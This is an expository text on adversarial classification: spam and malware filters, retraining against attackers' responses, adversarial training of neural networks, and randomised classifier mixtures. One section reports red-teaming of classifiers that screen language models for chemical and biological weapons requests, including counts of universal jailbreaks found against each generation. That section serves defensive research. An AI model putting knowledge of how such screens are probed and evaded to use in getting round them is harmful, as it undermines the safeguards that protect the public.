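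Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2015), in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*, concluded that neither reformulation nor cutting planes was clearly better, and suggested running both at once and stopping when one finishes. This could reduce the running time to between 50% and 75% of what either method takes alone, but it uses more processors. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) cites their work as showing that the two methods perform comparably.

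More recent tests support the same conclusion. *ROmodel* (2021), which describes software that offers both methods, reports a median time of 74 milliseconds for the single problem and 330 milliseconds for the loop. But in one test about where to build facilities, with an ellipsoidal set, the loop reached an optimal solution within ten minutes and the single problem didn't. The loop also did much better on a pooling problem, which involves choosing how to blend materials from several sources. The 2025 paper describes another study of pooling in which the loop did better because the formula made an already difficult problem more complicated.

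None of these experiments trained a classifier, and the time needed to find the worst case may be very different for classifiers. If the defender can find the best attack by sorting a list of words, checking thousands of emails in every round takes little time. But if each attack on a tree ensemble takes an hour, almost all the running time is spent computing attacks, and the defender saves more time by finding a faster attack routine or attacking fewer emails per round than by speeding up the training step.

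## Retraining on the attacker's responses

Retraining uses whatever training program the defender already has, whereas constraint generation needs a special one that computes which stored attack the spammer would send. The defender adds the attacker's responses to the training data as further malicious examples and trains again. Security teams had long done this informally before Li and colleagues added a stopping rule and proved a guarantee about the result.

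### The algorithm

For each original malicious input xᵢ, the defender keeps a set Nᵢ of the responses found so far, which is empty at the start. The algorithm, called RAD, repeats these steps:

1. Train the classifier on the original data plus everything in the sets Nᵢ, labelled malicious.
2. Run the attack routine on every xᵢ against the new classifier.
3. Add each response to Nᵢ if it isn't there yet.
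4. If step 3 added nothing new, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The routine always starts from the original input, so disguises don't accumulate. As with constraint generation, the loop must stop if the number of possible inputs is finite.

In the prize game, the defender sets the weight of "meeting" to −1.8 or −1.4, and the spammer wants profit. In the first round of training, the defender picks −1.8, and the spammer responds with "pr1ze" and "meeting". In the second round, the defender trains on the original spam, the disguised spam and the honest email. The total loss is 1.3 at −1.8 and 1.2 at −1.4, so the defender moves to −1.4. The spammer goes back to his original email, which is already in the data, and the loop stops. A defender who answered only the spammer's last move would return to −1.8, but this one stays at −1.4 because the disguised spam is still in the training data.

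If some filter can flag every stored attack by a wide enough margin to avoid any loss, retraining and constraint generation impose the same requirement on it. The three-word filter would go through the same three rounds under either method. The methods differ when some loss is unavoidable, because constraint generation counts the loss on one stored attack per spammer, while retraining adds up the losses on all of them.

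### A bound on the adversarial loss

The loss that retraining minimises is

L_N(w) = Σ (benign i) ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ (malicious i) Σ (x in Nᵢ or x = xᵢ) ℓ(f(x), +1) + δ·R(w).

Let w̄ be the weights when the loop stops, and L_A* the lowest adversarial loss that any weights can achieve. Then

L_A* ≤ L_A(w̄) ≤ L_N(w̄).

The first inequality holds because no weights can have a lower loss than the best ones. The second holds because the loop has stopped, so the data already contain the attacker's response to w̄ for every malicious input. L_N(w̄) therefore includes the loss on each of those responses, along with the losses on other stored inputs. Removing those other losses can't raise the total, and it leaves exactly L_A(w̄).

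The proof needs three things:

- The loss on an example is never negative. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.
- Every added example stays in the data at full weight. If three stored variants of an email have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.53, which is less than the 0.9 that the spammer can cause. A defender who re-weights or removes examples to restore the original balance of spam and honest mail therefore loses the guarantee.
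- The attack routine returns what the attacker would really send. If it misses a better attack, or the attacker has several best responses and picks another one, his email may not be in the data.

The guarantee is of limited use because any filter's adversarial loss is an upper bound on L_A*, and the defender can calculate L_A(w̄) directly by running the attack routine once more. The inequality mainly explains why retraining tends to work. An ordinary training program lowers an upper bound on the final filter's adversarial loss.

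### Why the bound can be loose

A spammer sends one version of an email, but retraining adds up the defender's losses on every stored version. If three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 1.6, while the worst-case loss is 0.9.

This can change which filter the defender chooses. Suppose the filter with those losses makes no mistakes on honest mail, and a second filter has a loss of 0.1 on each variant but 1.0 on honest mail. Retraining selects the second filter because its total loss is 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the first. If only the worst variant is counted along with honest mail, the first filter is better, with a loss of 0.9 compared with 1.1.

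In the prize game, retraining ends with a loss of 1.2, but the spammer's actual response to −1.4 causes a loss of only 0.3. The other 0.9 comes from a disguise he no longer sends. Like the worst-case game, retraining gives the defender no reason to prefer −1.4 to −1.2, even though −1.4 works better against this spammer.

The bound is tight when the filter flags most stored variants with enough margin that their hinge loss is zero. In the worst-case game, the defender can measure the gap by training once more on the same stored attacks, counting only the largest loss for each email. The minimum of that loss can't exceed L_A*, as with constraint generation.

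The loop can also stop at the wrong classifier if the attacker's aim is something other than maximizing the defender's loss. In the earlier example with two classifiers, constraint generation stopped at a loss of 3 when 1 was possible. Retraining from the same starting attack stops there too, and its bound of 3 is correct but unhelpful.

### When the attack routine misses some attacks

For a search with random restarts, Li and colleagues prove a weaker version. Let m be the number of malicious inputs, p_L the chance that the search misses the best attack on one of them, and p the risk of error that the defender accepts. If we count the attacker's successes instead of measuring their loss, then with probability at least 1 − p the optimum is at most L_N(w̄) + s, where

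s = m·p_L + ½·( √(q² + 8·m·p_L·q) + q ) and q = ln(1/p).

The first term is the expected number of missed attacks, and the second allows for bad luck. With 5,000 malicious emails, a p_L of 1% and a p of 5%, s is about 69. If more restarts reduce p_L to 0.1%, s falls to about 12.

The loop ends when the search finds nothing new, which is more likely in a round with many misses. The proof doesn't account for this and treats the misses in the last round as ordinary chance. A defender can avoid the problem by attacking the finished classifier again with fresh random starts and using the losses from that run.

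### Results on spam and digits

In their 2016 experiments, Li and colleagues compared retraining with the exact mixed-integer program on Enron emails, using 30 words as features. The retrained filter did nearly as well and took far less time to train. The exact program can't solve larger problems, so the evidence that retraining comes close to the optimum is limited to small ones.

The next experiments used 2,000 word features for the Enron emails and 784 pixels for handwritten digits, with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. The ordinary classifiers did much worse than the retrained ones when the attacker's penalty for changing inputs was low. The retrained classifiers did about equally well at every penalty level. The loop took between 5 and 20 rounds when run until nothing new appeared. Clustering the malicious inputs, as in the exact method, saved time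 without much effect on accuracy.

On unaltered test data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better. This is a little surprising, because a spam email that draws a new response in each of the first 19 of 20 rounds counts 20 times, which could lead the filter to block legitimate mail. Li and colleagues suggest that the added examples help the classifier generalise.

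The simulated test attackers solved the same kind of optimisation problem as the attack routine used in training, so the tests would also lack any type of attack that this routine tends to miss.

### Training against the wrong attacker

The defender may also get the attacker's costs wrong. In one test, the defender assumed that the cost of a change grows exponentially with distance, but the attacker's cost grew with the square of the distance. Retraining was still effective at stopping the attacks. In another test, the defender again assumed the exponential cost, but the attacker had the substitution cost, under which swapping equivalent words adds little cost. Li and Vorobeychik conclude from their tests of wrong models that retraining is considerably robust to such errors.

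These tests change how heavily each edit is penalized but not the list of possible edits. An edit that the attack routine can't make never enters the training data, however many rounds the defender runs.

The most realistic test used the emails that people had altered in Ke, Li and Vorobeychik's experiment. The researchers had fitted a model to those changes, and Li and colleagues used it as the attack routine. The retrained filter caught more of the emails people had submitted than an ordinary filter did. But the model and the test emails came from the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would do against other people.

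### Adversarial training of neural networks

Large neural networks take too long to train from scratch in every round. The usual method for them, adversarial training, alters the examples during a single training run. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe a version that repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
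2. Search for the permitted change to each example that raises its loss most, usually with projected gradient steps.
3. Replace the examples with their altered versions and take one step that lowers the loss on them.

The altered examples are then discarded. If the search takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Step 3 computes the slope with the attack held fixed, even though the attack will change once the weights do. Madry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions of the form "the maximum over x′ of L(w, x′)". If L is smooth and x′ is the maximiser, the slope of the maximum is the slope of L with x′ held fixed. For example, if the loss is (w − d)² and the attacker picks d between −1 and 1, the best choice at w = 2 is −1. The worst-case loss near w = 2 is therefore (w + 1)², which has a slope of 6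 at w = 2, the same as the slope of the original loss with d fixed at −1.

The theorem doesn't cover a profit-seeking spammer, because he isn't maximising the defender's loss. Even in the worst-case game, when two attacks tie, training against one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the losses under the two attacks are 5 + w₁ + 2w₂ and 5 + w₁ − 2w₂, and both weights are 0. A step against the slope of the first loss might lead to w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = −0.2. That lowers the first loss to 4.5 but raises the second to 5.3, so the worst-case loss rises from 5 to 5.3. In a real network, the search may not find the attack that maximises the loss.

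The proof of the retraining algorithm's bound also does not apply to adversarial training. It relies on a growing collection of attacks that contains the attacker's response to the final weights, whereas adversarial training discards each batch of attacks after one step. Li and Vorobeychik make this criticism particularly of methods that replace the original examples. They propose keeping all the attacks and taking gradient steps only on the new ones until no more appear.

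### When training never settles

Discarding old attacks can prevent a linear classifier's training from converging. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a zero-sum game in which the attacker can shift every feature of every example, malicious or benign, by up to ε. The two sides take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move.

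Suppose a weak feature averages 0.01 for malicious inputs and −0.01 for benign ones, and ε is 0.02.

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers it by 0.02 in malicious inputs, so their average becomes −0.01.
2. Training on these inputs makes the weight negative. The attacker now raises the feature instead, so the malicious average becomes 0.03.
3. Training makes the weight positive again.

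They prove that a nonzero weight on such a feature can't keep its sign in the next round if the feature's average is at most ε. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the weights as a whole never converge.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the same classifier. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the weak features just far enough to make their averages zero, and the classifier doesn't use them. Alternating responses don't reach an equilibrium, because the attacker always shifts the features as far as he can. In the three-step example, keeping the original inputs in the training data alongside the first attacks would help, because the weak features' averages of 0.01 and −0.01 cancel out.

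To test this, the researchers generated data with about 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss, as a defender can with any linear classifier, gave 70% on both. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% with the formula and about 20% with alternating training.

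That comparison on digits used five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods gave similar accuracy, but adding a second lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points. Adversarial training of neural networks normally takes one step per batch, so it may avoid the worst of the problem. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also cautions that such game-theoretic analyses cover toy models rather than practical networks.

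### Maximising errors instead of loss

The attacker wants a wrong label, but adversarial training has him maximise the training loss, which isn't always the same. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show this with a classifier that has many classes. Take ten classes and two possible attacks:

| | Probability of the true class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Label | Loss |
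|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 11% | 10% | correct | 2.21 |
| Attack B | 49% | 51% | wrong | 0.71 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, as is usual for neural networks. An attacker who maximises this loss picks A and fails, although B would have succeeded.

The reason is that the training loss is an upper bound on the number of errors. Lowering an upper bound forces errors down, so it is a sensible goal for the defender. Raising one need not cause any errors. Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective, the margin

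f_j(x′) − f_y(x′),

where y is the true class and j a wrong one. The attack succeeds when this is positive. Their routine searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin, while the defender still minimises the ordinary loss. Because the players now have different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum.

On nine leading image classifiers, this attack gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Training against it also reduced robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Under a ten-step gradient attack, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network fell from a peak of 46.7% to 39.9% at the end of training, while that of a network trained with the new method fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The peak accuracies were almost equal, so a defender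 who stops conventional training at the right moment gains little from the new method.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to training with the wrong objective. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* instead attributes it to features that the network falsely memorises after the training steps become smaller. The experiment with one small network on one set of images doesn't settle which explanation is right.

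The counterexample does not apply to a spam or malware classifier, because there is only one wrong label. The logistic loss on a malicious input rises whenever its score falls, so maximising the loss and maximising the margin give the same attack. The hinge loss can still hinder a gradient search, because it is flat while the score is above 1. For such a classifier, it matters more whether the attacker is penalised for his changes and gives up when the penalty is too large.

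### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The most systematic figures are for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

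| Images | Attacker's budget | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under AutoAttack | Average change from a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

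The figures in the last column depend on which ordinary model each model is compared with. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss of accuracy ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so the robust model made roughly 13 times as many mistakes on them.

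Smaller networks remain well below that level. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a 2025 method with 86.1% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 49.1% under AutoAttack. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), which uses a still smaller network, a 2020 method scores 81.1% and 50.1%, and a 2023 method scores 81.9% and 49.4%.

Li and colleagues saw no comparable drawback on spam. One difference is that image researchers let the attacker alter examples of every class, so the classifier needs a safety margin around each class, while a spammer can't alter other people's legitimate mail. Li and colleagues also penalized the attacker more for large changes, whereas an image attacker can make any change within a fixed limit without penalty.

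The image figures don't apply to malware, where the attacker can make large changes to a file as long as it still runs. Jurečková and colleagues reported high evasion rates against standard detectors and detectors retrained once, so their results don't show how well a detector could do if retraining were repeated until the attack routine found nothing new.

### Classifiers that screen language models

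Developers of language models face a similar contest. Some users try to get dangerous help from a model, for example with chemical or biological weapons, and classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. The AI company Anthropic has published results for several generations of such classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the first generation of these classifiers on examples generated by a language model. A written "constitution" listed which content was harmful and which was allowed, and the model generated examples of both. The researchers then varied these examples automatically and added a large pool of harmless ones to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new data.

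People then play the attacker in tests called red-teaming, looking for a single method that gets detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Per million queries |
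|---|---|---|---|
| separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| one classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| a cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The first system's output classifier wasn't given the question, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. The second system classifies each answer together with its question, which increased the computation required by about 50%. The third uses a small classifier on all traffic and sends only about 10% of it to a larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4.

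Finding two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the counts are small and the first system's rate would have produced about four. Skilled testers outside the main programme also found methods that worked across the questions against the third system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system adds a linear classifier that uses the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced these numbers. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation, and it needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the second system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that made the model answer all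 eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's answers.

This process differs from the retraining algorithm in that, between the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues kept the same kind of training data and changed what the classifier could read. The output classifier never received the question, so extra training examples could not have enabled it to use the question.

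## Randomising the classifier's decisions

An attacker who can work out how a fixed classifier decides can aim every attack at its weakest point. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný make this objection to fixed thresholds in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. If a system flags everything above a certain score, a rational attacker stays just below it. In one of their examples, an attacker guessing passwords decides how many to try per second, and the defender decides how many login attempts per second justify an inspection. If the limit is always ten, the attacker tries nine, but if the defender draws the limit at random, each extra guess raises the risk of inspection.

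### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a defender has two malware detectors but can run only one of them on each file. The table shows how often each detector catches each of two attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Detector 2 | 30% | 80% |

If the defender always uses detector 1, the attacker uses B, and the defender catches 20% of attacks. If the defender always uses detector 2, the attacker uses A, and the defender catches 30%. A defender who always uses the same detector can therefore guarantee catching at most 30% of attacks.

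A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, from which the player draws. If the defender uses detector 1 with probability q, the catch rates are

attack A: 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q,

attack B: 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q.

At q = 5/12, the defender catches 55% of either attack. This holds even if the attacker knows q, as long as he can't predict which detector will check a particular file. The defender can't guarantee more than 55% with these detectors, because an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between A and B limits each detector to an average of 55%.

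The guarantee applies to a single attempt. If the attacker gets three attempts and the defender draws a detector at random for each one, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. Against detector 2 alone, the probability that at least one of three tries with attack A succeeds would be 97%.

Randomising can also make an attack not worthwhile. In the prize game, the spammer gains 2.5 if his email gets through and loses 2 by disguising it. The disguised email gets through when the weight of "meeting" is −1.8 but not when it is −1.4. Suppose the defender announces that the filter will use −1.8 for 79% of emails and −1.4 for the rest. Disguising the email then gives the spammer an average payoff of 0.79 · 2.5 − 2 = −0.025, so he sends his original email, which both weights block. The defender's average loss is 0.21 · 0.3, or about 0.06, compared with 0.3 if the filter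 always uses −1.4. No fixed weight does as well, because any weight that blocks the disguised email gives the defender a loss of at least 0.2 on honest mail.

The announcement affects the outcome. If both sides chose at the same time, then in equilibrium the defender would use −1.8 for 80% of emails and the spammer would send the disguise 75% of the time. The defender's average loss would be 0.975.

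### When to mix evenly and when not to mix

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, ask how a defender should divide decisions between two classifiers of different accuracy. They begin with an attacker who tries to copy the classifier by watching its decisions. If the defender could learn a fixed classifier efficiently, the attacker can always copy it efficiently too, by running the same kind of learning algorithm on the classifier's own labels.

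A random mixture of two classifiers is harder to copy than a single classifier. If the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses classifier 1 with probability p, the attacker's best single copy is wrong about a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of decisions. In tests on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and chose between them with equal probability. This made copying less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the defender used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

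For targeted attacks, they assume that the attacker chooses one classifier and finds an input that certainly evades it. The same input evades the other classifier with probability 1 − Δ. His chances of success are then

attacking classifier 1: 1 − Δ + pΔ,

attacking classifier 2: 1 − pΔ.

The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, so the defender should use each classifier half the time, however accurate each one is. In the detector example, the answer is 5/12 because the two attacks aren't equally effective.

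If the defender chooses between two classifiers with equal probability, the attacker's success rate is 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Two classifiers that each make 5% errors can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attacker still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more and would do better against such an attack. Vorobeychik and Li treat this as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow, and don't recommend using bad classifiers.

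A defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs regardless of how the classifier treats each one, usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. In the simplest model of these attacks, the same share of inputs is affected whichever classifier the defender randomly picks, so using the less accurate one only adds errors.

Randomising can still help if the attacker targets the classifier that best matches the decisions he has seen. Suppose an attack on the better classifier spoils 40% of inputs and an attack on the worse one spoils 20%, whichever classifier is used. Without an attack, their error rates are 5% and 10%. Using the better classifier alone gives an error rate of 43%. Choosing between the two with equal probability can divert the attack to the worse classifier, which reduces the error rate to 26%. An attacker who anticipates the defender's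 errors would not be diverted, and the defender should not randomise against him.

Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam tends to be an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, a targeted one. Their advice assumes that the attacker tries to evade one classifier at a time. If he can find an input that evades both, it gets through however likely the defender is to use each one.

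### Deciding what to inspect

Choosing at random between two trained classifiers is a narrow form of randomising. In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), Li and Vorobeychik separate two tasks that a classifier normally combines. The defender first learns from past data what attackers prefer to send. The defender then makes the operational decision, setting the probability q(x) of inspecting each possible input x while accounting for evasion and limits such as the number of staff.

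A simple version of the resulting problem shows why it is a linear program. Let vᵢ(x′) be what attacker i gains if x′ gets past uninspected, after allowing for the changes he made, and uᵢ his best expected gain. Let P(x) be the share of incoming mail that looks like x, and K the share that staff can inspect. The defender solves

minimise Σᵢ uᵢ

subject to

- uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(x′)·(1 − q(x′)) for every attacker i and every x′ he could send;
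- Σₓ P(x)·q(x) ≤ K;
- 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x.

For example, a spammer can send a blunt advertisement worth 3 to him or a vague one worth 1. Each kind makes up half of the mail, and staff can inspect half of all mail. If they inspect every blunt email, he sends the vague version and gains 1. If they inspect 75% of blunt emails and 25% of vague ones, his expected gain from either version is only 0.75.

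With 50 words, this program has about 10¹⁵ inspection probabilities. Li and Vorobeychik replace them with a small number of coefficients on parity functions. For a set of words S, the parity function φ_S(x) is 1 if the email contains an even number of the words in S and −1 if it contains an odd number. The policy becomes

q(x) = Σ_S a_S·φ_S(x),

and the solver chooses the coefficients a_S. If staff inspect 80% of emails with "prize" and 20% of the others, then q(x) = 0.5 − 0.3·φ_S(x), where S contains only "prize". Two coefficients describe the policy for every possible email. Parity functions for all 2⁵⁰ sets of words could represent any policy, so the method has to find a compact selection that is good enough.

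Each attacker still has too many possible emails to list, so Li and Vorobeychik again use constraint generation, this time with the attackers' best responses to the inspection policy. They describe the resulting policies as near-optimal and report that the method was effective in extensive experiments. How close a policy comes to the optimum depends on which parity functions are selected, because the solver cannot find a policy that needs an omitted function.

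### An attacker who weighs gain against detection

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, the defender can choose among all possible classifiers. The defender faces an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker picks an input v, receives a reward R(v) whether or not the classifier flags him, and loses D if it does. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses F for flagging an ordinary user. Ordinary users pick v with known probabilities P_N(v).

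The payoffs depend only on the probability of flagging each input. In equilibrium, this probability never falls as the attacker's reward for the input rises, at least for inputs that ordinary users might send. The defender can produce any such set of probabilities by choosing a threshold at random and flagging every input whose reward reaches it. With 101 different rewards, the defender therefore needs to randomise over at most 102 classifiers, including one that flags nothing, instead of all 2¹⁰¹ possible ones.

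The probabilities follow from indifference. The attacker is willing to mix over several rewards only if a higher reward is exactly offset by a higher risk. The defender must therefore draw the threshold rᵢ with probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/D.

The defender is willing to leave the decision on an input v to chance only if flagging it gains as much from attackers as it costs in false alarms. If α(v) is the probability that the attacker sends v, this means p·α(v)·D = (1 − p)·P_N(v)·F, or

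α(v) = ((1 − p)/p)·(F/D)·P_N(v).

The attacker therefore imitates ordinary users, but only among the inputs with the highest rewards. These formulas hold inside the range of rewards over which the players randomise, but need some adjustment at its ends.

In one of their examples, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times for a reward of 1 each time, while ordinary users' accesses follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One in five agents is an attacker, D is 120 and F is 140. By the formulas, the attacker always hits the target at least 23 times. The defender never flags him at exactly 23 hits, but each further hit raises the probability of detection by 1/120, up to 64% at 100 hits, so his expected payoff is 23 throughout this range. With probability 36%, the defender draws the classifier that flags nobody. A defender who always flagged the heaviest users would do no better in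 equilibrium, because the attacker rarely hits the target that often and the false alarms would cancel the gain.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) acknowledges a long-standing doubt about whether people play mixed strategies. This doubt weakens the case for the defender's equilibrium strategy less than the attacker's, because software can draw thresholds with exact probabilities, and the equilibrium mixture guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does.

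The assumption about rewards is more restrictive. It suits a malicious app that has already earned money by the time the store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues say it doesn't suit a filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it. The defender also has to know the attacker's rewards. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) drop that requirement in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. Their solution is again a threshold, but on a less obvious score. They show that a defender who receives feedback after each decision can learn this solution, and that the loss from learning doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

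### Adding classifiers as well as attacks

When neither player's choices reduce to a short list, the double-oracle method can build the lists during the calculation. Constraint generation adds only attacks, whereas this method also adds classifiers. In a zero-sum game, it repeats these steps:

1. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which each player may mix only over the choices on his own list.
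2. For each player, find the best response to the other's mixture among all possible choices.
3. Add these responses to the lists. Stop if neither player gains from his response.

Here is how it solves the detector game, starting with detector 1 and attack A.

| Round | Detectors listed | Attacks listed | Defender's guaranteed catch rate | Upper limit for any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 20% | 90% |
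| 2 | 1 | A, B | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | A, B | 55% | 55% |

In the first round, the attacker's best response to detector 1 is B. In the second, he uses only B, and the defender's best response is detector 2. In the third, the solution to the small game is the pair of mixtures found earlier, and neither side can improve on them. The attacker's best response gives the guarantee and the defender's gives the upper limit, so the gap between them shows how far the current solution could be from the best. An attack that both detectors catch 60% of the time would never enter the list.

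As with constraint generation, the loop must end if there are finitely many choices, and its bounds hold only if the best responses are exact. The defender's best response is the classifier that does best against the current attacks, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary training can search for this classifier, but with a neural network it may not find it. The attacker's best response is often harder to find, because he has to attack a mixture of classifiers.

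Suppose a defender picks one of two filters at random, with equal probability, and each filter flags emails that score above 0. A spammer's email scores 1 under both, and the spammer may add one word. Adding "meeting" lowers both scores by 0.8, while adding "invoice" lowers only the first filter's score, by 1.2. "Meeting" lowers the average score more, but the email still scores 0.2 under both filters, so both flag it. "Invoice" gets the email past the first filter, which is used half the time. Choosing the word that most lowers the average score can therefore miss an attack that works.

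Perdomo and Singer note in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) that such an attack can be arbitrarily ineffective. They instead look for the change that minimises the highest accuracy among the classifiers. The attacker can also randomise. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some random mixture of attacks causes a given expected loss against every classifier in a set. They bound the number of attacks such a mixture needs and use a mixed-integer linear program to find the best mixture, or to prove that none is strong enough.

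*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017) also lets both players draw their strategies from probability distributions. It reports a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved on spam, malware and handwritten digits, even when the attacks differed from those in the model.

### The dispute over randomised neural networks

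Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a game in which the attacker can change any input slightly but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They prove that this game has no equilibrium without randomising, and that the defender can improve on any single classifier by mixing it with the best response to the optimal attack on it. Constructing this mixture begins much like a double-oracle calculation.

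In one example, 8 attacks can defeat the original classifier. Moving its boundary, as adversarial training does, blocks 5 of them but allows 4 new ones, so 7 succeed. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between the original classifier and one built in response to the attacks makes 6 of the old attacks work only half the time and allows 3 new ones that also work half the time. On average, 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks then succeed.

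In their experiments, Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on attacks against the first, then used the second for 20% of decisions. On CIFAR-10 images, the mixture was right 55% of the time under a gradient attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 or 3 percentage points. A longer version of the method keeps adding networks trained on attacks against the current mixture.

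Meunier and colleagues gave further theoretical support for randomising in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). They studied a zero-sum game in which both sides may randomise, showed that an equilibrium exists, and gave algorithms for learning a finite mixture of classifiers.

The experimental gains didn't hold up well against a later attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that standard gradient attacks on a mixture can miss a successful change to the input even when the classifiers are linear. Pinot and colleagues' attack used the exact probability of choosing each network, but it followed a combination of the two networks' gradients, which can point towards an input that fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works on one classifier at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the error of the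 whole mixture. ARC considerably reduced the accuracy of mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method.

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) found in *Lattice Climber Attack* that ARC can miss a change that fools two classifiers at once when few such changes exist. When they varied the angle between two linear classifiers, ARC did better at some angles and the averaged attack did better at others. Their attack searches for ever larger groups of classifiers that one change can fool. It has stronger guarantees for linear classifiers with two labels, and in their experiments it was better than existing attacks at fooling several classifiers at once.

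The theory depends on what a single classifier is allowed to be. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that a mixture's error under attack equals

the average error of its members under attack − the average matching-penny gap.

Suppose the defender draws a classifier at random. The gap on an input is the probability that some permitted change could fool the drawn classifier, minus the highest probability of fooling it with any single permitted change. If two equally likely classifiers can each be fooled, but never by the same change, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. If one change fools both, the gap is zero and mixing gains nothing on that input. In one example, no linear classifier has an error below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has an error of 1/4.

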